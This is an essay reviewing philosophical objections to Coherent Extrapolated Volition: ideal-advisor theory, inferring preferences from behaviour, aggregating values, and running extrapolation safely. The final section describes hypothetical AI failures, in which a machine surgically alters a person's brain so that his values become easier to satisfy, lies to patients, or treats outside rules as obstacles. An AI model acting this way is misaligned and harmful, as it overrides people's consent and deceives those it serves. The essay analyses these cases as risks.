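The last objection is that the ideal self might decide you are better off dead. It has known a far richer existence, and might see your life as you would see your own after severe brain damage. Death may sometimes be good for a person, so the advice alone does not refute the theory. Sobel worries that the ideal self may give this advice because your life falls short of its own, however good your life is in itself.

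### How well the replies work

Muehlhauser and crazy88 answer Sobel's objections with a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this model, a machine simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and appoints some of them to a parliament that votes and trades. They argue that this avoids all of the objections except the one about death.

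That count is generous. The parliament turns many voices into one verdict, but its voting rules determine how to trade off conflicting preferences, which is the problem Muehlhauser and crazy88 had raised against combining voices. The parliament also avoids amnesia, because no member has to live every life. For the same reason, as they concede, no member can compare its life with all the others. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

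These faults matter much less if the parliament's verdict is only evidence about a person's good than if it constitutes that good. Muehlhauser and crazy88 say they would know more about their own values after hearing the verdict, and that seems right.

Yudkowsky says that he already planned for a range of outcomes in the 2004 essay, and that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the hardware can model. This reply addresses the number of voices but not the disagreement among them, which is Sobel's concern.

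Yudkowsky denies that the right judgment of a life is the one you would make after living it. If he were a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he does not want his volition to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He would have the machine use an abstract model to reason about possible lives. Such a model has no memories to erase and does not create new people by simulating them in detail.

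The heroin example shows that living a life does not always qualify someone to judge it. But it gives a machine little help with parenthood or religious conversion, which also change what people want and which many people say taught them something. Yudkowsky admits that he has no good idea how a volition without conscious experiences could hold values about such experiences. His reply therefore removes the amnesia but leaves much of Sobel's difficulty about judging lives from outside.

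Tarleton has a better answer to Sobel's objection that your ideal self might recommend death because your life would seem a terrible loss compared with its own. People judge gains and losses from their current position, and a loss typically hurts two to two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases. Experimenters can use this to produce circular preferences, so a machine that needs consistent preferences already has to convert such judgments into judgments about outcomes. After that conversion, the ideal self would no longer see your life as a terrible loss, and it could recognize changes that would be large, joyful gains for you. This removes the bias Sobel describes, although an unbiased ideal self might still find some lives not worth living.

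Sobel has since become a prominent defender of the view that things have value because people value them, and he now thinks his 1994 article may have asked too much of the ideal self. According to Bramble, a postscript in Sobel's 2016 book suggests comparing possible lives two at a time, so that nobody has to hold them all in mind. Alternatively, one could measure how far a single life satisfies the person's preferences, giving it a score such as 74 percent.

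Bramble doubts that comparing pairs would produce a detailed ranking. He also doubts that people can judge how their lives are going if they know little about the alternatives. The percentage is also a flawed goal for a superoptimizer, because someone the machine had rewired to want only to lie on the ground would score 100 percent. The measure would therefore bring back the outcome that Muehlhauser and Helm wanted to avoid.

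### Why a hypothetical self should have authority

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information would change the person who received it. What a fact means to you depends on your character, and learning about every life you could lead would change it. She doubted that "the fully informed version of you" describes a single coherent point of view. Even if it does, you may have no reason to care what such a different person wants for you. Railton's ideal advisor takes into account that your circumstances differ from its own, but that does not explain why you should trust its judgment.

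Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that your informed self could reasonably want you to have a desire only if you had some rational way to acquire it. That depends on what the informed self could reliably convey to you. CEV has no such limit unless the programmers add one, as Yudkowsky tried to do with his notion of distance. Unlike an advisor, who has to persuade you, a superintelligent machine could act on conclusions that nobody alive can follow.

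In *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel quotes and answers in his 2009 article, David Enoch asks why anyone should idealize desires. He compares idealizing them to looking after a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Similarly, informing people's desires makes sense if the desires track some independent value. Enoch thinks that people who believe desires create value have a natural reason to count actual desires, and that their appeal to informed ones looks like a way of getting more plausible answers. He makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

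Sobel replies that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. To find out someone's favorite ice cream, a careful tester cleanses the taster's palate between flavors, even though the answer depends entirely on what the taster likes. Sobel adds that nobody trying to rig a theory would choose a test whose results are so hard to know. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

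Sobel's reply is convincing for the part of CEV that asks what people would want if they "knew more". It does not justify asking what they would want if they "were more the people we wished we were", because that replaces them with people who have different tastes. Treating ideal preferences as evidence of value avoids Enoch's objection, since idealizing would then make the evidence more reliable, as charging a watch makes it a more reliable guide to the time. But anyone who takes this view has to say what the preferences are evidence of, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 leave that open.

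Joe Carlsmith questions the authority of an idealized self by imagining a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to build a vast arrangement of tiny mirrors and light, but can't explain its appeal to the actual Carlsmith, who would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that anything settles whether galaxy Joe has understood his values or abandoned them.

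The ideal self might have authority if the right procedure produced it. CEV leaves the choice of procedure to people's wishes, since their volition is to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Carlsmith's argument raises a problem whether these are actual or extrapolated wishes. If actual wishes determine the procedure, they may be ignorant or contradictory, and nothing corrects them. If extrapolated wishes determine it, the machine already needs a procedure to find out which one to use. It could look for a procedure that the people it produces would endorse, but brainwashing can pass that test too, since a person turned into a paperclip maximizer may well endorse the process that did it.

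Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are advisors whom a person can choose to trust or ignore, and that this choice partly creates the person's values. An individual can choose case by case, consulting an imagined wiser self on one question and overruling it on the next. The programmers of an initial dynamic have less freedom. Because the machine needs a procedure before it starts, they must decide in advance which hypothetical people will represent everyone else.

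## How extrapolation could fail

Tarleton's abstract mentions "underspecified and uncertain areas for further research" without naming them. Muehlhauser and Helm end their chapter with a list of open questions. They ask which extrapolation algorithm to use and why, how to get a coherent set of values out of the brain, whose values to extrapolate, and how far those values will converge. They also ask whether a computer could carry out the process, and whether it could do so without unacceptable harm. Finally, they ask how to put the results into a machine's goals and keep them there while the machine improves itself, and how well people's values would survive an imperfect extrapolation.

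The questions are about how to find a person's starting values, choose a procedure to extrapolate them, combine the results for different people, and run the whole process safely.

### Finding the starting values

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, but people choose inconsistently. They may change their minds, for example, when the same options are worded differently. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a 2004 algorithm by Nielsen and Jensen that infers a utility function from inconsistent choices. This function gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it, and the algorithm treats inconsistent choices as random deviations from the "true" function.

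Muehlhauser and Helm suspect that the slips are systematic. They attribute many of them to habit, which comes from the brain's model-free system. For example, an office worker who moves to a new desk may keep walking to the old one for a week. Researchers might learn to predict when habit will override the model-based system's plans, and then disregard the choices people make at those moments. That could leave a consistent "hidden" utility function that the worker's behavior never fully expresses.

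This would work well for the desk, because nobody thinks the worker wants to sit there. It is less promising for values in general, partly because of evidence Muehlhauser and Helm report. The brain usually encodes value relative to a changing reference point, such as what a person is looking at or believes they own, and learning keeps adjusting the outputs of both systems. Muehlhauser and Helm don't show that the model-based system is free of these shifts. If it isn't, the hidden function may change from day to day.

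Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a perfectly stable function would be impossible to identify from behavior alone. In their model, a reward function represents what a person values, and a planner, which contains all the person's biases, turns those values into actions, but an observer sees only the actions.

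Mary, who wants cake but wishes she didn't, provides a small example. Suppose she never buys cake at a shop but always eats it when somebody serves it at a party. At least four explanations fit:

| What Mary values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Avoiding cake | She does what she values, but gives in when cake is in front of her |
| Eating cake | She does the opposite of what she values, except when cake is in front of her |
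| Avoiding cake at shops and eating it at parties | She always does what she values |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed list: leave cake at shops, eat it at parties |

Most people would say that Mary values avoiding cake and has a weakness for it, but all four explanations predict the same behavior. Watching her for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with a person's behavior, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They prove this in one line, by choosing a planner that produces the behavior whatever the reward function is.

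Scientists often deal with such problems by using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce Mary's behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a bare description of that behavior. The explanation that she values nothing and follows a list adds little to that description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

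Simplicity also fails to distinguish a person's values from their opposite. If p is the planner and R is the reward function, then p(R) is the behavior. Let −p be the planner that reverses the values it receives before acting on them. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the behavior is the same, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the ordinary explanation is longer than these rivals, since it has to specify every bias and its strength. Irrelevant numbers, for instance, seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the right answer is the shortest. But the argument about reversed values doesn't depend on the ordinary explanation being long, and it is enough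 to show that a machine needs more than behavior and a preference for simplicity.

Muehlhauser and Helm also want to use brain data, and Armstrong and Mindermann discuss something similar in an appendix. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and think, because he seems confident, that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer who could read the algorithm in her head would see whether she had based her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner.

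Brain data can therefore avoid the result, but only if the observer knows what the signals mean. Unlike the variables in Alice's algorithm, neurons don't have helpful names. Even with the right labels, somebody would have to decide which signals represent a person's values and which represent mistakes. Muehlhauser and Helm favor the model-based system because they expect people to endorse it on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a normative assumption, and argue that nobody can derive one from observation alone. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. People must therefore already share many normative assumptions, which programmers could give to a machine. But the programmers would have to do so before the extrapolation began, when nobody had yet reflected on the assumptions in the way CEV requires.

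### Choosing the procedure

People's judgments about what is rational are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Critics of CEV worry that extrapolated values would be similarly unstable, because a person's conclusions may depend on the order in which they hear arguments.

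Suppose Lena hears a persuasive argument for respecting people's choices and makes that a firm principle. When she later hears an argument for making people healthier against their will, she rejects it. If she had heard the same two arguments in the opposite order, she might have accepted the one about health and treated freedom of choice as the exception.

Defenders reply that a fully informed Lena would also know about this effect. Most people don't want their values to depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, so she would keep reflecting until her values no longer depended on it. This is a good answer to simple manipulation. A customer who learns that a salesman always shows the most expensive car first can allow for it. But Lena can know that the order matters without knowing which order was right. After reflecting on the effect, she may still find freedom more important,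 while the Lena who heard about health first still disagrees, and each may understand exactly how the other came to her view.

A machine could run the extrapolation in many orders and keep only the conclusions common to all of them. Yudkowsky's notion of spread similarly makes the machine more cautious when outcomes vary. The conclusions would be more reliable but fewer, and the machine would get no guidance on whether to put freedom or health first.

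The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, offers a little evidence that gradual correction can change beliefs more than necessary. He used a reasoning program to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time with another that fit the rest better. The program sometimes produced a set very different from the original, even though a consistent set existed that was much closer to it. Goertzel gives no figures, and he points out that CEV is not exactly the same process. But Muehlhauser and Helm's version of extrapolation seeks reflective equilibrium, which also involves adjusting judgments to fit one another, so it may have the same weakness.

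Goertzel also rewrites Yudkowsky's example of Fred and his plan to kill Steve. In Goertzel's version, Fred plans to marry Susie. He believes that sex appeal is a bad reason to marry and hopes to outgrow lust. A machine discovers that Susie attracts him because she reminds him of his mother, and predicts that a Fred without this attraction would be disgusted by the marriage. The reasoning is the same, but few readers would want the machine to overrule Fred this time. People who accept the verdict about Steve may be relying more on their views about murder than on confidence in the procedure. An initial dynamic would let the Fred who has no interest in Susie help choose the machine's goals in place of the Fred who loves her, though it would not necessarily interfere with the wedding.

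The condition that people "had grown up farther together" makes the procedure harder still. Muehlhauser and Helm call this condition especially vulnerable but don't explain why. One likely reason is that the outcome would depend on who influenced whom, and when, so the problem of order would recur with billions of people involved. Goertzel doubts that even a superintelligence could predict how people would respond to corrected beliefs, since each person's response depends on the people around them and small differences can grow.

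### Combining different people

Muehlhauser and Helm hope that extrapolation will bring people's values closer together. In their example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. If both learn that neither exists, their desires "may converge to some degree".

Johnny and Abir would also converge if they learned that one of their religions was true, so the example doesn't require atheism. But losing a desire is different from acquiring a shared one. They might stop wanting to worship and still disagree about alcohol, marriage and how to raise children, because they have come to care about these things for their own sake. The disagreement in the example also rests on a question of fact. People who disagree about how much a mouse's pleasure counts may agree about all the facts, and it is hard to say what information would bring them together.

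CEV does not need people to agree about everything. In Arbital's example, nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips, yet still disagree about the best pizza toppings. A machine could act on the first wish and leave the toppings to individuals. Many important questions, such as how to divide resources or which beings have rights, are more contested than the first and harder to leave to individuals than the second, so a machine would need some way to combine conflicting values.

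The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy four modest conditions at once. Roughly, the method must accept any individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If three friends rank three films as ABC, BCA and CAB, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

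In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm say that Arrow's theorem is a severe problem only if preferences are ordinal, meaning they rank options but have no strengths. They add that neuroscientists have found the brain encodes preferences cardinally, as quantities. If so, a machine could take into account how strongly each person feels.

Taking the strength of preferences into account does not remove the difficulty, because the machine would still need to compare strengths between people. Suppose a town must use a field for either a park or a road. Ann gives the park 10 and the road 0, while Ben gives the park 0 and the road 6. The totals favor the park by 10 to 6. Doubling Ben's numbers would describe his preferences and predict his choices just as well, but the totals would then favor the road by 12 to 10. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds for cardinal preferences when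 nobody can compare them between people.

Measuring neurons would not by itself show how much more one person cares about something than another. If a neuron in Ann's brain fires twice as fast as a similar one in Ben's, we can conclude that she cares twice as much only if we assume that equal firing rates mean equal concern in different brains. Muehlhauser and Helm elsewhere list comparing utility between people as a difficulty for machines that judge actions by their outcomes. crazy88 and co-author also note that even when preferences are expressed as numbers, it is unclear how one person's numbers relate to another's.

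Tarleton's variant, in which extrapolated people negotiate, may do better here. Under John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem, people choose the deal with the largest product of their gains. Doubling Ben's numbers doubles the product for every deal, so people would still choose the same one. But each person's gain depends on what would happen if the talks failed. If failure would hurt Ann badly and Ben hardly at all, he can hold out for more. The programmers would have to specify what happens if the talks fail, and their choice would give some people more power than others.

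Baum argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to find, so the machine's designers must decide whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. The designers can't leave the choice of whom to include to the extrapolated people, because they have to make it before they can extrapolate anyone.

Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition, gives up most of the extrapolation. He uses "volition" in its everyday sense, so if Fred wants to kill Steve, that is Fred's volition. A machine would look for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four measures: logical consistency, compactness, evidence for its beliefs, and average similarity to the sets that people actually hold. Goertzel thinks researchers could already test the idea on simple artificial agents.

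Goertzel's version makes it easier to see how much depends on technical choices, such as how to average. Suppose that one proposal is at distance 1 from nine people's values and distance 8 from a tenth person's, while another is at distance 2 from everyone's. The first proposal has the lower average distance, 1.7 compared with 2. Averaging the squared distances favors the second, because it gives more weight to the person who is far away. Goertzel regards these adjustable settings as an advantage and suspects that CEV would have them too if anyone stated it as precisely. Making the settings explicit at least lets people see what they are arguing about. But his method also needs a measure of how far apart two sets of values are, and people may disagree about that too. He suggests averaging their measures, but this requires another measure.

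Goertzel's method stays closer to what people now want, and he accepts that it would inherit more of humanity's bad qualities than CEV would.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that there is any common set of values. In their view, CEV suggests that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would reject. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, they hold that each culture has its own detailed morality, which is not built on a shared human core, and that people feel violations of their culture's local rules as strongly as violations of rules that other cultures share. Societies hold together despite these moral differences because they have norms, courts and legislatures for settling conflicts.

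This criticism overstates what CEV assumes. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the AI would act only where people's wishes cohere, so CEV allows for permanent disagreements. Leibo and colleagues are more persuasive if they mean that the remaining agreement would be too limited to be of much use. They add that even the goal of preventing AI from killing everyone is controversial. But the controversy they describe is mostly about whether to spend money on the problem now, and people can disagree about that while all wanting to survive.

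CEV could produce the kind of institution that Leibo and colleagues favor, since Yudkowsky allows that an initial dynamic might choose a legislature. The greater difference is in what happens to those who lose. Leibo and colleagues think that any shared AI system creates winners and losers, and that a society has to keep the losers engaged. People who lose an election can try again at the next one, but those whose values lost in a single extrapolation would have another chance only if the winners had provided for it.

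### Running the process safely

Extrapolation could do harm before it produced any result. crazy88 and a co-author point out that an accurate enough simulation of a person might be a person. A machine that simulated billions of lives could then create and delete billions of people. Yudkowsky prefers abstract models partly because of this worry, but a less detailed model may predict less well.

A machine might also change the people it was supposed to learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could happen even if the machine is almost certain what somebody values. Suppose it is 99% sure that a man's true values would stay the same if it operated on his brain, and assigns a 1% chance to their becoming whatever values the operation gave him. Without an operation, he scores 10 either way. The machine finds an operation that would leave him with a score of 9.9 by his present values, but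 100 by the new ones. The expected score is 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.8, so it operates. The numbers are invented, and the argument works only when some new set of values is very easy to satisfy and satisfying it lowers the score by the old values only slightly. The desire to lie on the ground, an example from Muehlhauser and Helm, is easy to satisfy, but for most people satisfying it would lower that score a great deal.

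Muehlhauser and Helm ask about imperfect extrapolation, and the answer is discouraging if the machine assumes nothing about how rational people are. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the gap between the best score available and the score achieved. Whatever the machine does, its regret will be at least half of the greatest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behavior. Reasonable assumptions about people rule out most of these cases, but that doesn't establish how much harm a small error in those assumptions would do.

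Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a safeguard against some of these errors. Their AI would aim at competence, meaning that it solves people's actual problems, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that even extrapolated wishes could not override. For example, patients may follow a treatment more faithfully if a doctor exaggerates how well it works. An AI following CEV would lie to them if it concluded that idealized humanity approved of such lies, whereas Kazeev and Phan's AI would have to encourage them honestly or decline to help.

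They argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs, honesty and predictable rules, so the limits favor no particular way of life. They concede that their defense comes from within one tradition, but reply that people can check the limits against something other than popular opinion, such as whether a statement is true. This reply works better for accuracy than for lawfulness, since people can apply an unjust law predictably. The best reason for the limits may be practical, since an honest machine gives people a chance to find out if an extrapolation has gone wrong.

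Kazeev and Phan focus mainly on systems that developers can still retrain. Muehlhauser and Helm had already argued that a superoptimizer would treat any rule outside its goals as an obstacle. Honesty would therefore have to be one of the machine's goals, and its designers would have to specify what counts as a lie and make sure the machine kept that definition each time it rewrote itself. Muehlhauser and Helm say that this requires a "reflective" decision theory, one that lets an agent reason about the choices it will make after changing how it chooses, and they leave it to decision theorists to develop one.
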